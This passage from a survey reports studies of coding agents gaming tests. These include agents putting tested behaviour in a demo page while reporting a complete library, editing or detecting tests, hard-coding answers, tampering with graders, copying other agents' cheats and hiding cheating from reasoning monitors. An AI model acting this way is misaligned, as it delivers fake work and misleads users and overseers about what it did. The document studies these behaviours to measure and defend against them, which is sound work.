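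The researchers judged the results with 222 tests that operate a page in a browser. For example, a test clicks a column heading and checks that the rows change order. Somebody therefore has to build a demonstration page that displays the table. Normally such a page imports the library and contains little code of its own. But the tests can pass whether the library or the page's own code does the sorting.

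Each agent attempted the task three times in each of three conditions, for 18 runs in total:

- In the first, the agent had no access to the tests and decided for itself when it was done.
- In the second, it could run the tests and see their names and results, but not their code. The instructions described them as "a development aid, not as the goal".
- In the third, the instructions dropped that warning. They told the agent to fix any failures and run the tests again, and to stop when the tests passed and it had covered what the task required.

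Without the tests, both agents delivered real but incomplete libraries. In three runs each, Claude's passed 165, 177 and 189 of the 222 tests, and GPT-5.5's passed 148, 166 and 173. In the run that scored 189, Claude considered testing in a browser but decided its unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, were enough. The 33 behaviours it missed were interactive ones that unit tests can't check.

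With the tests available, agents scored close to perfect, except in one GPT-5.5 run where the agent never used them and scored 161 out of 222. But several agents had put the tested behaviour in the demonstration page instead of the library. In one GPT-5.5 run that passed all 222 tests, the agent delivered a single 1,758-line file and no library. In others, the library existed but the page didn't use important parts of it.

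### Disabling the library

To find out which code was doing the work, the researchers examined four parts of each table: selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. One GPT-5.5 run had code for resizing in two places. This is a simplified version:

```typescript
// In the library, but the demonstration page never calls it
setColumnWidth(column, width) { /* stores the new width */ }

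// In the demonstration page
resizeColumn(column, change) {
  this.width[column] = Math.max(this.minimum[column],
                                this.width[column] + change);
}
```

Reading the code suggests that the library's version is unused. To confirm this, the researchers replaced the library's function with one that does nothing and reran the tests. If the page relied on the library, some tests should fail.

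| Part disabled in the library | Tests passed before | Tests passed after |
|---|---|---|
| Resizing, GPT-5.5 (apparently unused) | 29 of 29 | 29 of 29 |
| Resizing, Claude (in use) | 29 of 29 | 17 of 29 |
| Keyboard navigation, Claude (in use) | 34 of 34 | 19 of 34 |
| Keyboard navigation, GPT-5.5 (in use) | 34 of 34 | 27 of 34 |

Disabling the 12 apparently unused parts found across the runs never changed a test result. Disabling the three parts in use, as a control, caused failures, so the tests could detect a broken library when the page depended on it.

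The agents' final messages didn't reveal the problem. The GPT-5.5 agent in the first row reported that it had implemented the Angular library, including its selection, sorting and sizing services, and that all 222 tests passed. The files for those services existed, but no page imported them. In the run with no library, the agent still listed "standalone table primitives" among the things it had built. The tests really had passed, so a reviewer would have had to open the code to notice what was missing.

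### How the two agents differed

GPT-5.5 moved behaviour out of the library more often than Claude did. In all five runs where GPT-5.5 used the tests, the page did at least some of the library's work. In the sixth run, it never ran the tests and wrote a library with working code for all four parts. Claude left a total of three parts unused across two runs of the third condition. In one run of the second condition, Claude passed all 222 tests with all four parts working from the library.

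The agents' written plans fit this pattern only loosely. In one run, GPT-5.5 planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", and the library it built had no selection, sorting or resizing. But in the run just described, Claude also planned to find out from the tests "the minimum implementation needed", and it still built a proper library.

Access to the tests also changed how the agents worked. Claude spent 17 to 27 minutes on a run without the tests and 65 to 221 minutes on a run with them, in which it ran the suite 35 to 114 times. Neither agent wrote any unit tests of its own in the 12 runs where the judging tests were available.

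Three runs per agent and condition, all on one task, are enough to show that this can happen but too few to estimate how often. The third condition changed several instructions at once, so the experiment can't show which one mattered. The scores with and without tests are also hard to compare, because the researchers wrote the demonstration pages for the runs without tests and agents wrote their own in nearly all the others. A near-perfect score therefore measures the agent's page, and a library the page doesn't use could be better or worse than the ones that scored 148 to 189.

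### Single features and combinations

The Angular tests missed where the behaviour was. Visible tests can also miss behaviour itself, and this is easier to measure on a larger scale. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 systems-programming tasks, from a parser for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). Each task has visible tests, which mostly check one feature at a time, and hidden tests, which mostly combine features. The specification warns the agent that people will use the features together. If *s*<sub>visible</sub> and *s*<sub>hidden</sub> are the shares of each set that a program passes, then

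gap = *s*<sub>visible</sub> − *s*<sub>hidden</sub>

One task is to write a database that answers queries in the language SQL. The visible tests check separately that the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A hidden test might use a query like this one:

```sql
SELECT departments.name, COUNT(*)
FROM employees
JOIN departments ON employees.dept_id = departments.id
GROUP BY departments.name
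HAVING COUNT(*) > 5
```

The query joins employees to their departments, counts the people in each department and keeps the departments with more than five. Agents often wrote separate code for each operation. Each piece worked alone, but the grouping code couldn't find `departments.name`, because that column came from the join. One such database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. This task has only 11 hidden tests, so each one moves the score by about nine points.

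### The gap by model and task length

The study covers about 2,000 runs. In each run, an outer program repeatedly prompted the coding agent to improve its work, using one of three search strategies that differ in which version the agent continues from. Nearly all agents ended with almost perfect scores on the visible tests, so those scores were little help in identifying good programs.

Models with higher scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, tended to have smaller gaps, but even the strongest had one. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 had a gap of roughly 43 to 48 points under all three search strategies. More rounds of improvement didn't reliably close the gap, and the largest gaps often grew.

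The worst gap was larger on longer tasks. It was 21 points on tasks with reference programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000. According to the abstract, the gap grows by 28 points for every tenfold increase in length. The main text gives 27 points and applies the figure to the 90th percentile, the gap that only the worst tenth of runs exceed. Length explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so it is a poor predictor of the gap on any one task.

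Adding combined-feature tests to the visible suite had mixed results. On the SQL task, the average gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests the agents could make the features work together once they saw a failing test. On the task of writing a C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some combinations are hard to get right.

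Agents given the same instructions can also differ widely in how much worse they score on hidden examples than on visible ones. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), Claude and Codex tried to reduce a program's error score on data about Quran recitation. Both were told that researchers would also score the program on hidden examples, and that memorising the visible ones wouldn't help. On the visible examples, one Codex run scored 0.0075, compared with 0.0441 for the best Claude run. On the hidden examples, the same Codex run scored 0.0869 and the Claude run 0.0796, so Codex's lead had disappeared.

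### Does a gap mean reward hacking?

*SpecBench* calls its measure the "reward hacking gap" and treats any positive value as a sign that the agent gamed the tests. It argues that the hidden tests add no new requirements. The reference program passes both the visible and hidden tests, so a program that meets the specification should too.

This shows that a program with a gap has failed to meet the specification, but it doesn't show why. Suppose an agent honestly tries to build everything, and each feature works in 90% of ordinary uses. The agent then fixes every case that the visible tests try, so it passes all of them. If a hidden test combines four features and their faults are independent, the chance of passing is

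0.9<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.66

The gap is about 34 points, although the agent has done nothing except leave its work unfinished.

Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare, although one agent replaced its C compiler with a table of memorised answers. They also write that the SQL database with the 65-point gap is not a case of deliberate reward hacking. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, objects that *SpecBench* still counts the whole gap as hacking.

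The term "reward hacking" only partly fits a gap between visible and hidden test scores. In its formal sense, reward hacking doesn't require intent and occurs whenever improving a measurable score moves the program away from the real goal. But the gap can grow even when the program gets closer to that goal. If an agent raises its visible score from 50% to 100% and its hidden score from 30% to 60%, the gap grows from 20 to 40 percentage points, but the program is much better.

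An earlier version of the study, printed in the paper's appendix, has a similar problem. Agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors, and an attempt counted as hacking if the program ran faster on its own but didn't speed up the training of a whole model. By this rule, 73.8% of attempts counted as hacking. Some probably were, but a real improvement to one small program can also make no measurable difference to the model's training time.

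The Angular paper calls its result "building to the test" and distinguishes it from gaming a flawed measure, because the tests were correct, the agents couldn't read the test code, and a proper library would have passed. These points don't separate the result from *SpecBench*, whose visible tests are also correct and incomplete. The Angular paper is also inconsistent about the agents' motives. Its discussion first cites the agents' plans and describes putting the tested behaviour in the page as an "integrity failure", then suggests from their final messages that they may not have noticed the problem.

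Overfitting is a more neutral term because it describes the result without specifying how the agent produced it. Ahmed and Shinnar used it for their bug-repair patches, and it was already common in research on automatic program repair, as *A Systematic Literature Review on Large Language Models for Automated Program Repair* (2024) shows.

### Telling gaming from unfinished work

A gap in test results can't settle the question alone, but several other kinds of evidence can help. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) contrasts such a gap with direct observation of an agent hard-coding answers or changing tests.

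When code passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones, how strongly that suggests hacking depends on whether honest but faulty code could also have passed the visible tests. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) didn't treat this result as proof of hacking on ordinary programming problems. They had another model check the code for values copied from the visible tests, or fixed answers written to satisfy them. In their own arithmetic puzzle, the result alone was enough to show hacking, because the supplied test checks the answer exactly and a wrong answer can pass only if the model changes the test or the puzzle.

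Another method is to undo the suspected trick and recalculate the visible score. Kezendirane illustrates this with a task where an agent must match six orders to delivery records. The visible score is the share of orders on the agent's list that the agent has marked complete.

| What the agent did | Visible score | Orders handled correctly | Visible score after undoing the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
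| Tried all six, made mistakes in three and marked all complete | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Handled three and marked all six complete | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Handled three and removed the others from the list | 100% | 50% | 50% |

All three cases have the same gap, but a trick produced the visible score only in the last two. The method requires researchers to know which trick to undo. It also can't distinguish a deliberate shortcut from confusion, as Kezendirane acknowledges. An agent might remove orders from the list because it wrongly thinks they don't belong there.

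A baseline can show how much of the gap between visible and hidden test scores arises without gaming of the visible tests. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, notes that harder hidden cases, different scoring or random variation can also cause a gap. On a concrete building design task, it compared six models' gap with that of the best-known designs on the same cases. The models' gap was 0.107 larger on the benchmark's reward scale (95% confidence interval 0.019 to 0.187). About half of that excess was related to building size, which counts for more in the hidden cases.

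*SpecBench* includes a useful baseline, a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision in a separate project. The compiler passed 97.8% of the benchmark's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. This 14.5-point gap can't come from fitting the visible tests, because the project never used the benchmark's tests.

Most of the gap came from hidden tests that check whether the compiler rejects invalid programs, which it often failed to do. The visible tests cover only individual language features, and the compiler developers' own suite contained only valid programs. Zhao and colleagues see this as a milder form of reward hacking, in which the compiler was fitted to that suite. An equally good explanation is that nobody had tested whether it rejects invalid programs. One group of agents had a median gap of 55 points on the same task, so the compiler's gap, taken as a baseline,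 would account for only part of theirs.

The most direct evidence would come from giving the same agents the same tasks with and without the visible tests. If scores on the hidden tests were lower with the visible tests, then showing them would be doing harm. If the scores were the same or higher, the gap would mostly reflect work that the agents couldn't finish either way. The Angular experiment made this kind of comparison on a small scale, but *SpecBench* did not run agents without visible tests.

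The gap can also fail to reveal a problem. *EvilGenie* (2025) describes three cases in which Claude Code used a shortcut that passed both the visible and the hidden tests, because neither set included an input on which it failed. If the Angular researchers had written more hidden tests of the same kind, the GPT-5.5 run with no library might have passed those too, since its page behaved correctly. Its gap would then have been zero, even though it hadn't delivered the library the task asked for.

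## How often do agents cheat on tests, and what makes them do it?

Code that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones may only be unfinished, so counting cheating requires looking at what the agent did. Three things usually count as cheating: changing a test that somebody else supplied (unlike Lee's repair system, which weakened its own tests), writing code that gives right answers only for the inputs in the tests, and interfering with the program that runs or grades the tests. Clear cases were rare in the SpecBench runs, but agents there could usually pass the visible tests without cheating. Cheating is much more common when agents can't pass the tests honestly.

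### Tests that no honest program should pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes ordinary coding tasks and changes the tests so that they contradict the written request. The instructions forbid the agent to modify the tests and tell it to stop and explain if it finds a faulty one. An agent that follows the request and the instructions will fail the tests, so any pass counts as cheating.

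There are two kinds of change. Applied to the `kernS` task, they could look like this:

```python
# One-off: the expected value is now wrong
assert kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") == 3*x/(x-1)

# Conflicting: the right value stays, and a second line contradicts it
assert kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") == 2*x/(x-1)
assert kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") == 3*x/(x-1)
```

Claude Sonnet 4 made both kinds of change to 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 short problems from a collection called LiveCodeBench. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers discarded any changed test that the developers' fix or an empty patch could pass. They could not check the changed tests for the short problems because they had no reference solutions. Eight models then attempted the tasks. They could submit up to ten times per task and received a report of the failed tests after each submission.

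GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off short problems. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 cheated 50% of the time and o3 49%. Stronger models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Models cheated more often on tasks whose original versions were easy, perhaps because they needed less time to understand the surrounding code.

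The models also cheated in different ways. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, more than 79% of the cheats by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder consisted of editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used more varied methods. Some of their programs detected the test, and others kept track of earlier calls so that the same input could produce two different outputs. A few returned an object that counted as equal to whatever the test compared it with.

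Some of the passes counted as cheating are less serious than that term implies. In one scikit-learn task, the changed test required two references to the same class to be different objects, which makes no sense in Python. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed the assertion and explained why it was wrong. This broke an explicit instruction, but the edited test was correct, and without that instruction a developer might have welcomed the edit. The published categories don't distinguish edits that repaired a bad test from edits that disabled a good one.

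Not every task is strictly impossible. One conflicting Astropy test requires an error message to match both the name of a missing attribute and the name of the property that tried to access it. The testing library only searches the message for each name, so a message that mentions both would pass. The check with the developers' fix and an empty patch would not have caught this. Because of such cases, the true cheating rates are probably somewhat lower than the measured ones, but they can't explain cheats like creating an object that is equal to everything.

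### How often agents cheat when most tests are sound

Ordinary tasks usually have an honest solution, so a 54% rate on impossible tasks is weak evidence of how often a user will meet a cheat. *EvilGenie* tested agents under conditions closer to ordinary use, on 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems. The agents worked in a folder that contained the test script and most of the test cases, and they could read or edit both. In nine of the problems, the tests turned out to contradict the description or to accept only one of several right answers. The table shows how often each agent wrote in fixed answers for the test cases and how often it submitted a partial method, such as one that solves small inputs and returns a constant for large ones. The study did not count partial methods as reward hacking.

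| Agent | Fixed answers, 145 sound problems | Fixed answers, 9 flawed problems | Partial method, sound problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 0.7% | 44.4% | 0.7% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.1% | 33.3% | 20.7% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 22.2% | 0% |

In whole numbers, the three agents wrote in fixed answers 13 times, and nine of those cases came from the nine flawed problems. If *q* is the share of tasks with tests that an honest program can't pass, *c*<sub>1</sub> the cheating rate on those tasks and *c*<sub>0</sub> the rate on the rest, then

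overall rate = *q* × *c*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *q*) × *c*<sub>0</sub>

Experiments on impossible tasks measure *c*<sub>1</sub>. Predicting the overall rate for a real project also requires *q* and *c*<sub>0</sub>, which vary from project to project. *q* is unlikely to be zero, because OpenAI found serious defects in at least 16% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which developers had already screened.

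Nine flawed problems are too few for reliable percentages, and the agents in the table are old. Anthropic runs a similar test on newer models and reports the results in its system cards, which describe each model's safety testing. The figures below for the first two models come from *Reward Hacking*, a summary of one of those cards, and the figures for Claude Opus 4.7 come from the website AllThings.How.

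| Model | Cheated on impossible coding tasks | With a prompt against cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

All three models predate Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the table doesn't describe the strongest current agents. These percentages could come from as few as 40 attempts per condition, so small differences between models may be due to chance. The models' response to the prompt improved more than their default behaviour did. But prompts of this kind can also increase cheating. On impossible tasks that involve operating a graphical interface, Claude Opus 4.6 cheated 24.0% of the time without such a prompt and 31.6% with one.

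### Recognising a cheat

*EvilGenie* also compares three ways to detect cheating automatically: running held-out tests, checking whether the agent edited the test files, and asking a language model to judge the finished code.

Held-out tests added little help in detecting cheating. On the sound problems, nine programs passed all the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Four of them were honest attempts with a missed case or a slow algorithm, three used a partial method, and only two contained fixed answers. Held-out tests also miss cheating programs that fail the visible tests. Two of Claude Code's three programs with fixed answers on sound problems failed this way because the agent had written in answers for only a few of the cases.

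Checking for edits to the test script produced mostly false alarms. Gemini CLI deleted or changed the script on about 4% of the valid problems, but its solution was correct every time. It seems to have been tidying up, as if it had written the script itself.

The model judges did best. On the sound problems, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. The evidence is thin, however, because only 12 of 308 submissions were labeled as cheats. People reviewed the submissions that at least one method had flagged and spot-checked some of the others, so most cheats that every method missed would have counted as honest code.

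Judging was also easier here than it would have been in a large project, because each solution was a single short file. Zhong and colleagues gave their judges recorded runs known to have passed impossible tests. The judges recognised 86% to 89% of the cheats on the short problems. On the SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%.

In one of the missed cases, the task was to stop Django from using two outdated option names. The changed test required the code to use the outdated name when a user supplied both the old and new names. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and justified it as backward compatibility, and the judge accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agent had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. A judge that reads the agent's reasoning has the same difficulty, and a plausible reason is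 easier to find in a large project with a long history.

### Instructions and a way to stop

The wording of the prompt substantially affected how often agents cheated. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the short problems with conflicting tests, all of which forbade editing the tests. Under the two loosest, which were simple requests to implement the specification, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time. The strictest included an instruction to stop and explain the fault if a test was faulty, and not to shape the code to pass. Under that prompt, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%. None of the prompts made a significant difference to performance on the original, solvable problems.

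Strict wording helped less on the SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time even with a strict prompt. Giving the agent a working way to stop made a larger difference. The strict prompt told the agent to stop, but the scaffold kept reporting the failures and asking for another submission. When the researchers let the agent end the run by flagging the task for a person, cheating rates for OpenAI's models dropped sharply.

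| Conflicting SWE-bench tasks | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser prompt | 66% | not reported | 55% |
| Strict prompt | 54% | 49% | 50% |
| Strict prompt and permission to stop | 9% | 12% | a much smaller drop |

Much of the cheating by GPT-5 and o3 in the main experiment therefore came from putting them in a loop that they had no honest way to leave. So the headline rates are a poor guide to chat sessions where the agent can say that a test looks wrong, but they may be a better guide to automated pipelines that send the agent back to work until the tests pass. Averaged over the models, allowing several submissions instead of one also raised the success rate on solvable SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.

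How often agents cheat also depends on their access to the tests. When the tests were hidden, agents almost never passed the impossible versions of the tasks, but they also solved fewer of the original ones. When agents could read the tests but not change them, they solved about as many original tasks as with full access. Read-only access also stopped most cheating by Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly edited tests, but it could not stop agents from writing code to fit a test they had read.

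### Copying another agent's cheat

Agents increasingly work in groups and read each other's code. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to find out whether cheating spreads from one agent to another. Vaid registered the study's plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose favourable analyses afterwards. Each problem contained one faulty test, as in *ImpossibleBench*, and the instructions forbade writing code to get around it. An honest agent could either submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault.

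Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and there was nothing to copy. Only the teams had been told that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance, and Vaid found that this one sentence caused the extra cheating, although it didn't permit cheating. When agents working alone were given the sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, and when it was removed for teams, only 4 of 68 agents did.

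One accepted cheat in the record had a large effect on three of OpenAI's models:

| Model | No accepted cheat in view | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, followed the rule and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it saw an accepted cheat. This is the most direct recent evidence on that model, but it covers only one kind of task, which offered an easy way to be honest.

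Agents might copy a cheat in the record because they see that the system tolerates cheating, or because they learn how to cheat. To separate these reasons, Vaid changed only the code's label. Agents copied the code much more often if the record marked it as accepted. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, which suggests that approval matters. But 68% is still far above the rate for agents working alone, so seeing the method evidently matters too. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read every submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The rejected code stayed visible, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw it cheated.

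Honest agents could counteract this by speaking up early. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One message that named the faulty test and the rule reduced that to 12, and a second message reduced it to 2. The warning was much less effective once a cheat had been accepted into the record, and 82% of agents still cheated after reading it.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. So whether cheating spreads must depend heavily on the problem, but two problems are too few to show why.

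The effect on later work was similarly limited, mostly to the same conversation. Some agents continued in the same conversation to a second problem with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they measure how readily agents copy a cheat, not how often one would appear in a working team.

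### Training on tests that can be fooled

Companies train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. For coding tasks, the score usually depends on whether the tests pass. If a cheat passes, training reinforces it just as it would a real solution.

Suppose honest attempts pass with probability *a*, attempts that use a certain exploit pass with probability *b*, and the model uses the exploit in a share *x* of attempts. Its average reward is

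*R* = (1 − *x*)*a* + *xb* = *a* + *x*(*b* − *a*)

If *b* is larger than *a*, the reward rises with *x*, so training pushes the model towards the exploit. The push is strongest on tasks the model can't yet solve, where *a* is close to zero.

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) looked for such exploits in training runs of one of its own models. The team had already removed later commits from the project histories and cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it. An automated review then searched the recorded attempts for suspicious behaviour. Overall, 60.0% of attempts passed their tests.

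| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Writing the patch with the grader in mind | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampering with the program that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up the fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
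| Retrieving the published solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Most of these behaviours were associated with a below-average pass rate, so they may not have helped agents pass in this environment. Retrieving the published solution did seem to help. The pass rates are weak evidence of either effect, because agents may turn to tampering on tasks they are already failing, and tasks whose published solution the agent can find may be easier for other reasons. The review also flagged behaviour that might not be cheating, such as reading a project's history, which is often part of honest debugging.

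In another experiment, the team added a monitor that checked each attempt against a list of known shortcuts and reduced the reward when it found one. Reviewers added shortcuts to the list as the model discovered them. The table shows averages over three benchmarks, and the first column is the sum of the other two.

| Training | All passes | Passes the monitor flagged | Passes it did not flag |
|---|---|---|---|
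| Without the monitor | 68.8% | 28.6% | 40.2% |
| With the monitor | 61.1% | 0.6% | 60.5% |

Anyone comparing only pass rates would have chosen the model trained without the monitor, although it solved far fewer tasks without a flagged shortcut. Its honest performance got worse late in training while its pass rate stayed high. These were regular SWE-bench tasks that could be solved honestly, so training can produce heavy cheating even when the tests are not impossible.

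The share of exploits a monitor has to catch depends on how often the model can solve the task honestly. If the monitor cancels the reward for a share *d* of exploits, cheating earns less reward on average than honest work when *b*(1 − *d*) falls below *a*. With the rates above for retrieved solutions, where *a* is about 60% and *b* about 72%, the monitor would have to catch about 17% of exploits. If the model solved the task honestly only 10% of the time and *b* stayed the same, the monitor would have to catch about 86%.

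The 0.6% comes from the same monitor used to train the model, so a model that had learned to cheat in ways the monitor doesn't list would also get a low figure. In earlier work by Baker and colleagues, cited by Vaid, training penalised a model when a monitor found cheating in its written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. The Qwen monitor also checks actions, which are harder to disguise than reasoning.

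### How many training tasks have weak tests?

How easily an agent can cheat depends on the tests. Rajan asked models to write patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks that would pass the tests without solving the issue. He then ran each successful patch and the developers' fix on the same inputs, and counted a task as exploitable if the two behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 4 exploited 22.4% of 49 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 exploited 57.8% on average over three runs. A stronger model will find weaknesses that a weaker one misses, so the same tests become easier to cheat as models improve.

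The 57.8% includes patches that differ from the developers' fix only on inputs the issue never mentions, and some of those differences may be harmless. For 21.8% of tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5's patches behaved incorrectly on an input the issue describes. The tasks were the first in the collection, all from Astropy or Django, and the model had instructions to look for weaknesses. These rates measure how often the tests can be exploited, and an agent trying to do its job would exploit them less often.

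Rajan also checked a public set of agents' runs that had already been used for training and had been kept because their patches passed the tests. Among 873 patches whose text differed from the reference fix, 19.4% gave a different answer on a case described in the issue. A model reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes and most of the others to be harmless variations. Some of the wrong fixes were ordinary mistakes with a serious effect, such as one that left a login service no longer requiring an encrypted connection. Others were cheats. One patch made an exception for the exact item the test checked, and another recognised the test's random numbers and looked up the answers in a table.

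It is unclear whether a few percent of bad examples does much harm. Rajan makes no claim about it but cites one preregistered experiment on simple Python problems, in which training on leaky tests changed the score on unseen tests by only 0.2 points. The effect in the Qwen results was much larger, but that training was long and used complex tasks where the model could search for shortcuts itself.

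### Does cheating lead to other misbehaviour?

In 2025, Anthropic researchers led by MacDiarmid reported that models that learned to cheat in the company's training environments also began to misbehave in unrelated tests. Outsiders could not check this on Claude. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with four open models. The team published the results, data and trained models.

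Researchers trained models on programming-contest problems with three known weaknesses in the grading. In one version, the prompt described the weaknesses and asked the model not to use them. In another, the prompt did not mention the weaknesses, but the model had already been trained on about 70,000 invented articles and papers that described them. For comparison, the researchers trained models in the same way with the weaknesses removed.

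All four models learned to cheat in the first version under most settings. In the second, the two Olmo models learned to cheat but the two GPT-OSS models did not. Wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. In the second version, the Olmo models misbehaved in 6% to 13% of the evaluation on average, mostly in a single test called Frame Colleague, where rates ranged from 15% to 65%. The increase over the comparison model was clear for the larger Olmo model but less so for the smaller one, whose comparison model had also drifted. In a version that accidentally combined both methods, the larger GPT-OSS model misbehaved less after training.

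Some of the misbehaviour may also have been unrelated to cheating. For two of the models, training on the invented documents alone raised the rate of misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not seen in its own experiment. Golechha and colleagues conclude that cheating appeared consistently but wider misbehaviour did not. Small open models may differ from Claude in ways that matter here, so the result weakens the general claim without refuting Anthropic's original finding.

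A later experiment by some of the same Anthropic researchers again suggests a link. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a model called Hacker-Opus. They report that the version they started from never carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, and they regard reward hacking as a plausible cause of the change. But comparing the model before and after training can't by itself separate the effect of the cheating from that of everything else the model learned. The researchers also say that reward hacking is very hard to remove from large-scale reinforcement learning and will probably get harder to remove as models improve.

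### One model with three scores

Cheating also makes it hard to measure an agent's ability. METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In some runs the agent used its trial submissions to extract information about hidden tests, and in one task it obtained hidden source code containing the expected answer.

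The evaluators then had to decide what a cheated run is worth. Suppose an agent attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheats count as failures, 70% if they count as successes, and 50% (3 of 6) if the evaluators discard them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice had this effect:

| Treatment of cheated runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
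|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Each of the three ways to score a run in which the agent cheated has a drawback. Counting it as a failure can understate the agent's ability, because the agent might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Counting it as a success credits the agent with work it didn't do. Discarding such runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Only 5 of the 228 tasks are meant to take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

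METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors based on the long-term trend and other benchmark results, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had the right to approve the published text, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, because developers who can see this kind of cheating would probably notice something worse. METR says it could become more worried if detected cheating fell sharply in a later model, because it would be hard to tell whether the model had stopped cheating or learned to avoid detection.

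## Which changes make an agent's checks more trustworthy?

The easiest change is to ask the agent for better tests. Chen and colleagues saw no clear gain when they told agents to write test files, but their prompts didn't say what kind of test to write. Dan Luu's September 2026 Zstd experiment, the source of several bugs described earlier, included more specific requests.

### Naming a testing technique

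In Luu's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, had to implement Zstd in the programming language Rust. Luu compared 26 prompts, one of which added nothing about testing. Most of the others named a technique, a testing library or a formal tool (software that proves statements about a program or a model of it). One joke prompt told the agent to make no mistakes. In four further conditions, the agent had a skill, a file of instructions it can open while it works. Each condition had 80 runs at medium reasoning effort and 80 at a higher setting, and Luu ranked the conditions by the share of runs whose program passed every hidden test.

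The prompt with no testing instructions ranked above 21 of the other 29 conditions. In most runs, the agents wrote the tests they would have written anyway and added a little of the technique named in the prompt.

| Instruction | What the agents did in 160 runs |
|---|---|
| Test-driven development | Wrote about twice as many tests as usual |
| Differential testing | Compared two versions of something in 135 runs, mostly something trivial |
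| QuickCheck, a library for testing general properties on random inputs | Checked only one property in 63 runs |
| TLA+, a tool for modelling a system's behaviour | Built a model in 159 runs, but Luu found no case where a problem in the model changed the Rust code |
| Kani, a tool that checks Rust code directly | Caught one non-trivial bug |
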